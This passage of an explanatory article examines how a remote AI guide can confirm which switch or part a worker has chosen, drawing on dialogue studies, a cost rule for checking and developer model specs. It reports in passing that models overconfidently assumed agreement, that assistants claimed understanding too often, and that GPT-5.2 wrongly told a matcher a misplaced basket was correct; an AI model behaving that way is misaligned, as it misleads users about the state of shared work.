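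The order of the last three is a judgement and can change with the circumstances. For example, a finger in a blurred picture is worse evidence than a number read aloud. The ceiling light gives the best evidence, but only after the worker has acted, so a guide can rely on it only when a wrong choice does no harm. Turning off the sockets for a moment is usually harmless, but opening the wrong valve may not be.

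Checking whether the light goes out can also reveal a wrong label that the worker would miss by only reading out a number. But the main switch would also turn the light off, so the guide should ask whether the bathroom light is still on. Even if it is, the worker needs a separate test to show that the wires in the ceiling are dead.

### How much an answer is worth

Some invented figures show how much these kinds of evidence can differ. Suppose 1,000 workers hear the same description and 800 of them put a finger on the right switch, so a given worker has a 0.80 chance of being right. The guide asks whether they have found it. Of the workers who are right, 95 percent say "Yes, got it", and so do 80 percent of those who are wrong, because most of them also believe they have found it.

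The guide could instead ask for the number printed beside the switch. In this example, 98 percent of the workers at the right switch read out the correct number, and 2 percent of those at the wrong switch give that same number.

| Answer | Workers at the right switch | Workers at the wrong switch | Chance that a worker who gives this answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, got it" | 760 | 160 | 0.83 |
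| Any other reply to that question | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| The correct number | 784 | 4 | 0.995 |
| Any other number | 16 | 196 | 0.08 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which divides the number of workers who are right and give the answer by the number who give it at all. For "yes, got it", the calculation is

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83.

The guide therefore learns very little from a yes. It learns more from a hesitant reply, which lowers the chance that the person has the right object from 0.80 to 0.50. A guide that treats "um, I think so" as a yes loses that information.

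Asking "are you sure?" adds little, because a worker who has mistaken one switch for the other will probably still believe it when asked again. If everyone who said yes repeats it, the same 760 workers who are right and 160 who are wrong remain, and the chance that a worker has the right switch stays at 0.83. A yes is only about 1.2 times as likely from a worker who is right as from one who is wrong (0.95 ÷ 0.80), whereas the correct number is 49 times as likely (0.98 ÷ 0.02). Even if each yes were independent, the guide would need 23 of them to match the evidence from one correct number.

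The 2 percent figure depends on how the guide asks. If it has already said "the kitchen switch with the 6 on it", a worker at the wrong switch may repeat the 6 without looking. If 60 percent of workers at the wrong switch did this, a correct answer would raise the chance that the worker is at the right one only to about 0.87. The guide should hold back one feature for the check. For example, it can ask for the kitchen switch next to the one marked "bathroom", then ask what number is on it.

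The number must also differ between the switches that the worker might confuse. The bathroom switch has a 6 as well, so checking the number would not reveal that the worker had slipped one place to the right. In the top row described earlier, the guide could ask for the label on the next switch to the right. Only a worker at the ceiling light switch would answer "bathroom". A worker at the socket switch would answer "kitchen", and one at the bathroom switch would answer "water heater". Whether this extra check is worth the worker's time depends on how serious a mistake would be.

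### When two people agree on different things

Real conversations show how often people seem to agree on an object but have different ones in mind. In the HCRC MapTask, a collection of 128 recorded conversations, one person described a route past landmarks on a map and the other drew it. Their maps differed slightly, and neither could see the other's. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify the landmark each person had in mind at each of 13,077 mentions. A researcher checked GPT-5's answers for 504 mentions by hand and found mistakes in 5.6 percent.

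The two people had different landmarks in mind in only 1.8 percent of mentions. The rate was 0.2 percent when the landmark was the same on both maps, but 12 percent when it appeared twice on the speaker's map and once on the listener's. A guide with a complete list of the switches is in much the same position as the speaker if the tenant has noticed only one of the two switches marked "kitchen".

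In one conversation, the person giving directions had two places called "vast meadow" on their map and meant the lower one. The other person's map had only the upper one. The second person asked "a vast meadow?" and got a yes, but the name fitted both places. They then said it was just below the blacksmith's and the carpenter's, which described the upper meadow. The first person accepted this and continued from there. When the first person later mentioned the lower meadow again, the other couldn't find it. A worker's own description is therefore useful only if the guide compares it with the object the guide originally meant, rather than accepting any plausible description.

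### Lego models with and without a view

Clark and Krych compared guides who could check by looking, only by talking, or not at all. A director had a model made of six to eight large Lego blocks and told a builder how to copy it from loose blocks. Each pair made ten models. In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's work area, and in another 14 a low barrier hid it. Ten more directors recorded their instructions, and ten builders later worked from the recordings, which they could pause and rewind.

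| Arrangement | Average building time per model | Models with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Work area visible | 90 seconds | 5 of 140 |
| Work area hidden | 194 seconds | 7 of 140 |
| Recorded instructions | 245 seconds | 39 percent |

Pairs without a view took twice as long but made hardly any more mistakes. They used 450 words per model, compared with 213 for pairs with a view. For the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, they spent 21 percent of their time checking the position of blocks already in the right place, compared with 5 percent for pairs with a view. The similar error rates are encouraging for a guide that has only a voice link, provided that it does the checking. The directors who recorded their instructions could not check, and some of the recordings were very poor. The worst led one builder to make mistakes in all ten models and a second builder to make mistakes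 in nine.

As in the bicycle repairs, the researchers checked only the finished work, so the experiment doesn't show how often builders first reached for the wrong block. The mistakes they counted also included blocks in the wrong position.

When the director could see what they were doing, builders did much of their communicating with their hands. After hearing which block to take, they often held one up for the director to inspect. After hearing where it went, they held it just above that spot without attaching it, which Clark and Krych call poising. In 16 video clips that Clark and Krych studied closely, poising made up 40 percent of the builders' actions and holding up a block another 21 percent. Builders usually poised a block before the director had finished describing the place.

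The directors changed their sentences midway in response to what the builders did. Jane, one of the directors, was saying where a block should go when Ken held it over the right place. She broke off 0.3 seconds later to say "yes", then finished her sentence. Another builder, Tess, tried four places in about four seconds while her director rejected the first three and accepted the fourth. Directors interrupted themselves in this way at least 44 times in the 16 clips, and in most cases they never finished the original sentence.

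Helpers also relied more on what the person did than on what she said. Helen told Molly to take the green piece, which lay right in front of her. Molly said "m-hm" but didn't reach for it, so Helen described it again. Molly nodded, said "m-hm" and still didn't move. She had apparently understood all along, so the second description was unnecessary, but Helen had good reason to doubt the "m-hm" when Molly didn't reach for the piece.

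A guide with a camera can likewise ask the person to hold a finger beside the switch. It then has to answer quickly, because the builders expected a yes within about a second and could take a longer silence to mean no. A slow guide can reduce the risk of confusion by saying at the start that it needs a moment and by naming the switch when it answers.

### Catching a mistake before the hand gets there

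People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze can reveal a misunderstanding early. The GIVE project (Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments) provided a way to test this with a game in which a computer guided players by voice through virtual rooms and told them which wall buttons to press to open a safe. In *Enhancing Referential Success by Tracking Hearer Gaze*, Koller, Garoufi and colleagues compared three versions of the guide. The 31 players each played one game with every version.

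One version gave feedback only when the player asked for help or made a mistake. Another tracked the player's movements and said "yes, that one" or "no, not that one" when only one button was in view and the player had moved or turned towards it by a set amount. The third gave this feedback as soon as an eye tracker showed that the player had looked at a button for 0.3 seconds.

| Feedback based on | Right button pressed first | Right button pressed first in hard scenes | Requests for help per game |
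|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6% | 80.6% | 2.26 |
| Movement | 89.8% | 85.2% | 1.77 |
| Gaze | 93.4% | 90.4% | 1.14 |

The hard scenes had distractors that matched the colour in the description. In the easy scenes, players always pressed the right button first, whichever version they had. Gaze feedback was reliably better than no feedback. It also led to more correct presses than movement feedback, but that difference could be due to chance.

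Timing probably explains part of the difference. In *Using listener gaze to augment speech generation in a virtual 3D environment*, a paper on the same experiment, Staudte, Koller and colleagues report that the first "no" came about 4.0 seconds after the start of the description with gaze and 5.2 seconds with movement. After that "no", players pressed the right button without asking for help 84 percent of the time with gaze and 68 percent with movement. In one game, the movement version detected the mistake only when the player was almost at the wrong button, and the player pressed it before they could react.

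These results come from conditions that favored gaze tracking. Koller and colleagues excluded nine games, all from the gaze version, because the tracker had too often failed to record the player looking at any button. The computer also had the exact position of every button. And a player who looks at a button may still be searching, so saying "yes, that one" can give away the answer. The player may then press the correct button by following that hint, without having understood the description. At a fuse box, it would be safer to use gaze only to warn of a mistake, and to wait until the person points to the object or reads out its number before confirming it.

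Mitev, Renner and colleagues (2018), in *Towards efficient human–machine collaboration*, tested gaze feedback with real Lego blocks and eye-tracking glasses. Their system gave either a full description or a short one that fitted several blocks, such as "the big red building block", and then corrected the person's gaze. When the correction was "no, not that one", people took 17.6 seconds to pick up a block, compared with 14.3 seconds after a full description without feedback. A second group was corrected with directions such as "further left", and took 12.0 seconds after a short description and 12.8 after a full one.

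Most people in both groups preferred the full description. People picked up the wrong block in 8.7 percent of cases overall, but Mitev and colleagues don't break this figure down by type of instruction, so we can't tell which type led to the fewest errors.

### Models that assume agreement

An AI guide can get all this evidence and still misjudge it. It may see the right switch, describe it, and assume the worker has the same switch in mind before the worker has answered. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested vision-language models for this mistake using the MapTask conversations. They marked one mention of a landmark and asked the model whether the two people had the same landmark in mind at that point. The correct answer was yes for 72 percent of the 13,077 mentions. In another 26 percent, the people hadn't settled on a landmark yet, and in the rest they had different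 ones in mind.

The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered correctly. The model always had the conversation from the beginning to the end of the current part of the route.

| What the two people had in mind | Conversation alone | With both maps | With the listener's map only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same landmark | 59.0% | 82.2% | 87.2% |
| Nothing settled yet | 69.1% | 52.3% | 41.9% |
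| Different landmarks | 47.3% | 45.6% | 25.5% |

The "listener" is the person who drew the route. The maps improved the model's overall score because most of the true answers were yes and it now answered yes in 73 percent of cases, up from 52. But it became worse at detecting that the people hadn't agreed yet, which is when a guide should wait. The small drop with both maps in the last row could be due to chance.

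Written descriptions of the maps had almost the same effect as pictures of them, while blank pictures made the model answer no most of the time. The problem therefore seems to come from information about what is on the maps. When that information showed that both people could be talking about a landmark, the model tended to conclude that they were. It was also confident when it was wrong, so having it ask for confirmation only when its confidence is low wouldn't fix the problem.

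Li and colleagues (2026) tested five small models (2 to 12 billion parameters), using versions that answer without reasoning first. Four of them answered yes more often when they were given the maps, though the largest, Gemma 3 12B, did so only 23 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B answered yes less often. The test measured how the models judged conversations between other people. They could not ask questions of their own, so it did not measure how they would behave as guides.

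Larger models may do much better. GPT-5 produced the labels for this test, and it agreed well with the human check when it had to record each person's interpretation separately. It still missed one long misunderstanding, in which the person giving directions had mistaken the end of the route for the start. Li and colleagues (2025) think GPT-5 missed it partly because it could see both maps at once and overestimated how much each person knew.

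A designer can borrow the idea of separate records by having the guide's software store, for each switch the worker has to find, which switch the guide means, what the worker has said or shown, and whether the worker's response would have been different at another switch. The software can then withhold "turn it off" until the worker has said or shown something that fits only the intended switch. To test whether a model needs this safeguard, the designer can give it a clear photograph of the fuse box, stop the conversation just before the worker replies, and see whether the model gives the instruction anyway.

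## Deciding whether to ask, check or go on

The guide needs a way to decide which steps to check. If it checked every step as carefully as one involving a live wire, it would wear the worker out. A person changing a printer setting, for example, would have to read out a label before each of ten button presses, and would soon start answering without looking.

The answer depends on the chance that the worker has the wrong object (p), the chance that a check would expose the mistake (d), the harm of acting on the wrong object (H) and the cost of the check (c). If the guide goes on without checking, its expected loss is p × H. If it checks, it pays c for certain and still suffers the harm when the check misses a mistake, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × H. Checking is the cheaper choice when

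p × d × H > c.

In the earlier example, 160 of the 920 workers who said "yes, got it" had the wrong switch, so p is about 0.174. Reading out the number exposes 98 percent of mistakes. If the burden of that check is one unit, the check is worthwhile when 0.174 × 0.98 × H is greater than 1, or when the harm H exceeds about 5.9 units. The unit can be anything, such as five seconds of the worker's time, as long as the burden and the harm are both measured in it.

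| What the guide has heard so far | Chance of the wrong switch | Harm above which the number check pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 5.1 units |
| "Yes, got it" | 0.174 | 5.9 units |
| A hesitant reply | 0.50 | 2.0 units |
| "Yes, got it", then the correct number | 0.004 | About 240 units |

The worker's yes barely changes the threshold. The last row is for a second check as good as the first, and it assumes that a worker who passed the first check by mistake is no more likely than anyone else to pass the second by mistake. That is rarely true if the guide just repeats the question.

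An easy check can still be a poor choice if it misses most mistakes. Suppose asking "are you sure?" carries a burden of half a unit but exposes only one mistake in five. Asking is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistake exceeds about 14 units, and the number check becomes the better choice well below that level.

The rule leaves out the time spent on false alarms, which occur when workers at the right switch misread its number, as 2% do. Counting three units for each false alarm raises the threshold only from 5.9 to 6.2 units.

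### Earlier work on the same choice

Paek and Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to conversation in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000). They observed that people seem to weigh asking for clarification now against sorting out a misunderstanding later, and they built this comparison into Quartet, a design for spoken dialogue systems. Quartet estimates how likely it is that the conversation is on track, and how likely it is to have failed in each of four ways: the user may not be attending, the system may not have recognized the words, it may have misjudged what the user wants, or the two may not be engaged in the same activity. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

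A prototype receptionist for Microsoft's offices was based on Quartet. A visitor looked into its camera, said he was there to visit Fred Smith, and asked it to contact Smith. The speech recogniser turned the end of the request into "way you contact in", but the receptionist still gave a high probability to a visit, so it said it would call Fred Smith right away. Asking the visitor to repeat himself would have added little. A system with serious doubts can ask a general question ("You want a shuttle, right?") or explain the doubt by saying that it may not have heard correctly.

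Paek and Horvitz suggest getting utilities from users, through experiments or by asking directly. Their receptionist system risked only a wasted phone call, but the designer of a guide for electrical work can't let a worker in a hurry set the value of avoiding a shock.

### A wrong menu button and a live wire

If a unit is five seconds, a worker who presses the wrong button in a printer menu loses about two units pressing "back" and trying again. The number check would save 0.174 × 0.98 × 2, or about a third of a unit, but take a whole unit. The guide should therefore go on and check from the screen whether the worker pressed the right button.

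The rule needs only a rough figure for the loss from an electric shock, which nobody can value exactly. If we set it at 100,000 units, the number check saves about 17,000. Even after the worker reads out the correct number, a 0.4 percent chance of a mistake leaves an expected loss of over 400 units. The guide therefore needs another check, preferably one that can't fail for the same reason, such as testing the ceiling wires before anyone touches them.

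Checks also vary in how long they take. In the call about the smudged prints, the customer took about two minutes, or 24 units, to find the counts the operator wanted. A check that long, if it were as good as reading the number, would be worthwhile only above about 140 units of harm. A guide can often shorten the check by asking before the worker leaves the machine.

Whether a step is reversible changes the harm. If the worker notices a mistake in time, they lose only the effort of undoing it. Suppose nine workers in ten who turn off the wrong switch see that the ceiling light is still on and correct themselves, at a cost of three units. The tenth goes on to touch a live wire. The average harm of a wrong switch is then

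0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100,000 ≈ 10,000 units.

Turning off the wrong switch can be reversed in a second, but it's still a serious mistake if the next step can't be undone. The guide should therefore consider whether the worker will notice the mistake before that step. If the worker is about to cut a cable, noticing afterwards would be too late, so the guide has to check first that it's the right one.

### When the guide misjudges its own certainty

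All these figures depend on p, which the guide has to estimate. Suppose it estimates that 2 percent of workers who say yes have the wrong switch, when the true figure is 17.4 percent. It will then skip the number check unless the harm is at least 51 units, rather than 5.9. At a harm of 40 units, skipping the check saves one unit but adds 6.8 units of expected harm.

A guide that overestimates the danger wastes at most the effort of a check each time, whereas one that underestimates it can lose many times as much. Even so, not every doubt about the estimate justifies a check. If 2 percent and 17.4 percent seem equally likely, the guide should use the average, 9.7 percent, and check only when the harm exceeds about 10.5 units.

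A model's confidence is a poor estimate of p if it is high even when the model is wrong, as Qwen3-VL's was when it judged whether two people had the same landmark in mind. Paek and Horvitz's Quartet system partly addresses this problem by keeping a record of the conversation. If the user repeatedly corrects a goal that Quartet had high confidence in, the system lowers the value it gives to assuming a goal in the same circumstances.

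A guide used by many people can also count how often a number check reveals a wrong switch after a confident yes. It must sometimes check when there seems to be no need, because checking only in cases of doubt can't show how often it is wrong in the other cases. These extra checks belong on steps where they only delay the worker by a few seconds.

### Choosing the question

Once a check is worth making, the guide has to decide what to ask. Suppose it has told the worker to put a finger on the fourth switch from the left in the top row, and the camera picture is too blurred to show which one the worker chose. A worker could easily start counting after the big red main switch and end up one switch too far to the right. The guide's estimates, again invented, are as follows.

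| Switch | Label | Number | Chance that the finger is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kitchen | 32 | 15% |
| 4 (the referent) | Kitchen | 6 | 50% |
| 5 | Bathroom | 6 | 30% |
| 6 | Water heater | 16 | 5% |

A good question leaves few plausible candidates, whatever the answer. The next table assumes that the worker reads correctly. Its third column shows how often the guide would name the right switch if it always chose the most likely one left after the answer. The last column shows how likely a mistake still is after the answer that fits switch 4.

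| Question | Possible answers | Guide names the right switch | Chance of the wrong switch after the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What number is on it?" | 6 (80%), 32 (15%), 16 (5%) | 70% | 38% |
| "Does it say 'kitchen'?" | Yes (65%), no (35%) | 80% | 23% |
| "What does the label say?" | Kitchen (65%), bathroom (30%), water heater (5%) | 85% | 23% |
| "What are the label and the number?" | A different answer for each switch | 100% | 0% |

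The number is the worst of the four to ask about here, because the most likely mistake is the bathroom switch, which also has a 6. To choose a good question, the guide needs some idea of how the worker might have gone wrong.

"Does it say 'kitchen'?" and "What does the label say?" are equally useful for deciding whether to go on. But if the worker answers the second question with "bathroom", the guide also learns that they are one place too far to the right and can correct them without asking another question.

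Neither label question is enough for a live wire, because a 23 percent chance remains that the switch is the socket switch. Asking for the label first, and then for the number if the label is "kitchen", takes 1.65 questions on average. Starting with the number takes 1.8. Asking for both at once takes one slightly longer question and is probably the best choice over a voice link.

Paek and Horvitz use a more general method called value of information. For each possible question, the system finds the best action after each answer, then averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of questions, so the system looks only one question ahead, which earlier research had found to be a reasonable approximation.

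A simpler approximation is to ask the question that most reduces entropy, a measure of how uncertain the guide is about which candidate is the right one. The guide starts with 1.65 bits of uncertainty. Asking for the label removes 1.14 bits on average, and asking for the number removes 0.88. But entropy doesn't measure harm. If switch 6 fed a home oxygen machine instead of a water heater, a question that ruled it out could be worth asking even though there is only a 5 percent chance that the finger is on that switch.

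### How often models ask, and where

AI models may not ask even when asking would be the better choice. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used recorded conversations in which one person taught, comforted or tried to persuade another. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each conversation up to a given point and had it write that person's next message. In the lessons, 3.8 percent of the human teachers' messages asked the student to clarify something, compared with 0.6 percent of the model's. In the emotional support conversations, the figures were 3.1 percent and zero.

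Training may be partly responsible. Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The model's questions and acknowledgements matched those of people less as this training went on. In the training data, 18.4 percent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8 percent of the preferred ones.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used records of real conversations with assistants and reports that people are three times as likely to clarify as language models. This compares users, who clarified in 6 percent of their turns, with AI assistants, which clarified in 2 percent. In another collection, where a person played the assistant, the assistant also clarified in only 2 percent of turns, so the result doesn't show that AI assistants ask less than human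 ones. The 2023 experiment is better evidence for that, because the person and the model had the same role in the same conversation.

The later paper does show that users corrected misunderstandings more often with AI assistants (18 percent of their turns) than with human ones (3 percent), although the tasks were not the same. Corrections also came in runs. In one set of records, 12 percent of conversations began with the user signalling a problem, and after one such turn the chance of another was 30 percent.

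In 45 percent of their turns, the AI assistants gave the user more than they had requested instead of asking what they meant. In a written answer, this can be a sensible way to cover several meanings. It doesn't work at a fuse box, where turning off every switch that fits the description would also turn off the wrong ones.

Shaikh and colleagues (2025) also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests to a chatbot. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded correctly to 96 percent of the requests that needed no question, but to only 2 percent of those that called for one. The second figure probably overstates how often the models failed, because a program had labelled the requests by predicting which would lead to further questions or corrections. One of those it picked was "What causes tailbone pain?", which a model can answer usefully without asking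 anything.

The robot instructions in *Seeing Isn't Resolving* are closer to a guide's work than RIFTS is, because RIFTS doesn't test references to objects. On those instructions, a small Qwen3-VL model usually failed to detect when the wording fitted several objects of the same kind.

A model can confirm too much and still ask too little, because most confirmations don't help distinguish the right object from a wrong one. "Great, you've found the kitchen switch" adds a turn, but a person at the wrong switch could accept it just as easily. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found that the assistants said too often that they had understood, which can give users a false sense of agreement, and GPT-5.2 made routine confirmations in the basket task.

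Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 percent of its messages in the support conversations, well above the human supporters' 28 percent. They also measured how well the timing of the model's questions matched that of the human supporters' questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two people. Agreement on clarification fell from 0 to slightly below 0, though people agreed with each other most about when to clarify.

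The first fault was therefore the number of questions. A prompt corrected that, but the questions were still poorly placed. Placement greatly affects how many mistakes a guide can catch. If a worker picks the wrong object in 10 of 100 steps and the guide has time for 20 checks, checks placed at random will reach only two of the ten mistakes on average, while checks placed where the objects look alike or the worker hesitated may reach most of them.

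One way to improve the timing of questions is to have a separate program decide when the model should ask. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict when a request would cause trouble, and added an instruction to ask only in those cases. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 54 percent on RIFTS, compared with an average of about 23 percent for models without it. This result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a program of the same kind had chosen the test requests. In a guide, the separate program could apply the cost rule to each step and signal when the model should check.

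Newer models have replaced all the ones tested in these two papers, and they may ask more often and at better moments. A designer can test a new model by giving it a set of fuse-box conversations, half of which contain a dangerous ambiguity, and counting its questions separately in each half. A single total would not distinguish a model that asks at the right moments from one that asks at random.

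### What developers tell their models to do

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), under the new text, models should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives, and check when they expect that a person might not endorse their own request on reflection.

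Much of this concerns the model's own actions. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This is close to the cost rule, but the danger in OpenAI's example comes from the model's own action, whereas an AI guiding a worker at a fuse box only gives instructions, which the worker carries out.

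The passages on honesty apply more directly to advice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new text, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. The 2025 version recommended expressing uncertainty to reduce the damage from errors such as a wrong medication dose. A guide that follows this would admit when it can't tell a 6 from a 16 in the picture. But honesty about uncertainty doesn't by itself make the guide wait for an answer before giving the instruction.

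Under the revised Spec, models should also account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. If telling someone to turn off a switch counts as an action, a shock is a foreseeable consequence of their turning off the wrong circuit. This is an interpretation, and the rule sets no threshold for when to check.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model Claude to consider, among other factors, how likely a harm is and whether it can be reversed when deciding whether and how to help with a request. These two factors correspond to p and H in the cost rule. A request for help replacing a light fitting easily passes that test, but the danger of choosing the wrong switch arises later, while Claude is guiding the person through the task.

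Mowshowitz notes that the Spec now lets users explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects. That may be reasonable for a model tidying someone's files, but a tenant in a hurry might also tell a guide to stop asking about numbers. In Newsroom America's summary, users direct the model within limits set by the application's developer, so a company that builds a guide for electrical work can make the check compulsory. It should also enforce the check in its own software, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

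## Repairing a failed reference and keeping names stable

If the worker reads out "32" when the guide expected "6", the description has failed and they have to repair it. Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, wrote a program that makes such repairs, based on Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account of how people reach agreement. Writing a program requires spelling out every step, which makes it easier to see where a repair can go wrong.

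### How a repair works

The program treats a description as a plan for finding an object. Each part of the plan narrows down the objects the listener is considering, and the plan succeeds if exactly one is left. For "the kitchen switch", the listener starts with the switches they know about and keeps those marked "kitchen". Their response depends on how many remain.

| Objects that fit | Listener's judgement | How the description can change |
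|---|---|---|
| One | Accept | No change |
| Several | Postpone the decision | Add a detail or replace one |
| None | Reject the part that ruled out the last candidate | Replace that part |

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, either person may change the description, and both must accept the result. A listener who doesn't know which object is meant can therefore offer a guess.

Suppose the guide means the kitchen switch with the 6 on it and asks the worker to put a finger on "the kitchen switch". Two switches fit, so the worker postpones the decision and asks, "the one next to the cooker switch?" That is the socket switch, so the guide rejects the added detail, keeps the rest and offers a replacement: "No, next to the bathroom switch." Now only one switch fits, and the worker accepts. Heeman and Hirst's example follows the same pattern. One person mentions "the weird creature", the other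 asks "in the corner?" and the first replies "no, on the television". The program, playing the second person, had two weird things to choose from, a fern and a television aerial, and picked the fern arbitrarily.

A description can also fit nothing. If the guide asks for "the kitchen switch with the 16 on it" and the worker finds two kitchen switches but no 16, the worker rejects the number, though it may be correct. If the guide wants the water heater switch and is using an old plan that calls it "kitchen", the label is the mistake. Heeman and Hirst's program attributes the failure to whichever part of the description rules out the last candidates. That depends on the order in which the program tests the parts, and for details such as these the order is arbitrary. A guide should therefore ask what the worker can see before it changes the 16 to a 6.

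Heeman and Hirst also require each person to accept the other's judgement that a description is faulty, even if they had thought it adequate themselves. The printer operator did not do this when they kept to the menu chart after the customer read out different options.

The program's main weakness for remote guidance is that a repair begins only when somebody notices a problem. Heeman and Hirst also assume that both people already know about all the objects, so their model doesn't cover a worker who has seen only one of the two kitchen switches.

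The recorded conversation behind their example shows how people recover from a mistake they discover late. In it, the first speaker agreed that the creature was in the corner. When the partner explained that it was just a fern plant, the speaker used the fern as a landmark and said, "No, the one to the left of it." A guide can do the same with a wrong switch: "That's the one with the 32. Leave it on, and move your finger one switch to the right." The wrong switch is a good landmark at that moment because the worker is touching it and the guide knows which one it is.

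### Names that two people have settled on

Pairs in the tangram game settled on short names such as "the ice skater". In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes these pacts as temporary agreements that grow out of particular partners' shared history and that those partners can renegotiate. At the fuse box, the guide and the worker might settle on "the ceiling switch". The switch isn't labelled "ceiling", so the name works only for people who remember how they arrived at it.

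Changing a settled name can mislead the worker, who reasonably expects the same object to keep the same name. If the guide has said "the ceiling switch" three times and then asks whether "the kitchen breaker" is off, the worker may think the guide means the other kitchen switch. A guide that has to change a name should connect the new one to the old one, as in "the ceiling switch, which the manual calls the lighting breaker".

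A stable name can also preserve a mistake. Two people in the map conversations agreed on "vast meadow" while thinking of different meadows, and repeating the name would not have helped them. The guide should confirm the object before it shortens the description. It also has to return to the full description if the worker hands the phone to somebody else, who hasn't agreed on the short name.

### When the object changes

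Physical work alters the objects that people are talking about, and a name that depended on the old state stops working.

| Description | What happens | Description that still works |
|---|---|---|
| "The loose screw" | The worker tightens it | "The screw nearest the hinge" |
| "The open valve" | The worker closes it | "The valve at the window end" |
| "The bolt on the left" | The worker takes out both bolts and puts them on the floor | "The longer bolt" |
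| "The toner cartridge" | The worker unpacks a new one, so there are two | "The cartridge you took out of the machine" |

An outdated description is much more dangerous when it fits another object than when it fits nothing. If the guide mentions a loose screw that has since been tightened, the worker will say there isn't one, and they can start to repair the reference with little harm done. But suppose the worker at the pump closes the valve at the window end and opens the one at the door end. "The open valve" now describes the valve at the door end. A guide that still uses it for the valve at the window end will send the worker to the wrong one, and the worker will have no reason to object because the description fits.

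The safest names are based on features that the work doesn't change. If there are none, the guide can refer to what the worker has done, because "the screw you tightened first" stays true whatever happens to the screw later. This relies on the worker's memory and on the guide correctly identifying which screw that was. Before taking something apart, the worker can also label the parts with numbered tape, so that each part's name moves with it.

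These suggestions rest more on reasoning than on experiments. The closest evidence comes from a game that Wang and colleagues used, in which one player described one of 20 pieces on a board and the other had to find it. After each correct choice, that piece moved to a random place, so a description of its position soon became useless. Human pairs still found the piece in 99.8 percent of rounds. But the pieces kept their shapes and colours, whereas a repair may leave a part looking quite different.

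### Twelve baskets, four times over

In the basket experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a guide, called the director, described the same 12 baskets in each of four rounds, in a new order each time. The matcher had to find the baskets and put them in that order. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2. The matcher also had extra baskets as distractors (four according to the paper's text, but six in its pictures and prompts, for a total of 18 baskets). The partners could type as many messages as they liked and saw their results after each round.

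| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in the first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | About 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | About 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |

The change for people directing GPT-5.2 could be due to chance, but the other three are too large for that. Human pairs reached over 90 percent by the last round and used fewer words each round. One pair finished in 28 minutes with two mistakes, both in the first round. By the third round they were calling one basket the "scary rodent", a name the matcher had helped come up with.

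The pairs that most resemble an AI guide and a human worker got worse fastest, losing 15.3 percentage points per round. At that rate, a pair that began at 85 percent would be at about 40 percent by the fourth round. Zeng and colleagues identify two apparent causes. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so even a matcher who understood the description put the wrong basket in the slot. It also kept introducing new words for baskets that the matcher had already found.

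One conversation shows both successful and failed repairs. GPT-5.2 described a deep basket with a dark handle, and the matcher replied that two baskets fitted. The model said to take the darker one with the narrower band, and the matcher found it. In the second round, the model described the same basket almost as it had at first, mentioning the thin band but not that this was the darker of the two, and the matcher needed four more questions to find it. In the third, the model instead described a basket shaped like a cat's head, and the matcher placed that one. In the fourth, it described a basket that the matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, the model answered that the placement was correct. Two people who had struggled with the same pair of baskets called one of them "the one we worked hard on last time".

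Some matchers stopped asking GPT-5.2 for clarification after their first attempts. This is a serious problem for a guide because the worker's questions may be its only warning that a description has failed. When asked whether working together had become easier, matchers gave GPT-5.2 an average of 2.1 out of 5 and human directors 4.9.

When GPT-5.2 was the matcher, it often repeated the director's whole description and asked for unnecessary confirmation. One director described a basket as the front-facing rabbit with red eyes. The model asked whether it had little feet, and the director added the feet to later descriptions. By the fourth round the director had dropped the red eyes, but the model added them back to the description.

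### Does this show that the model can't build common ground?

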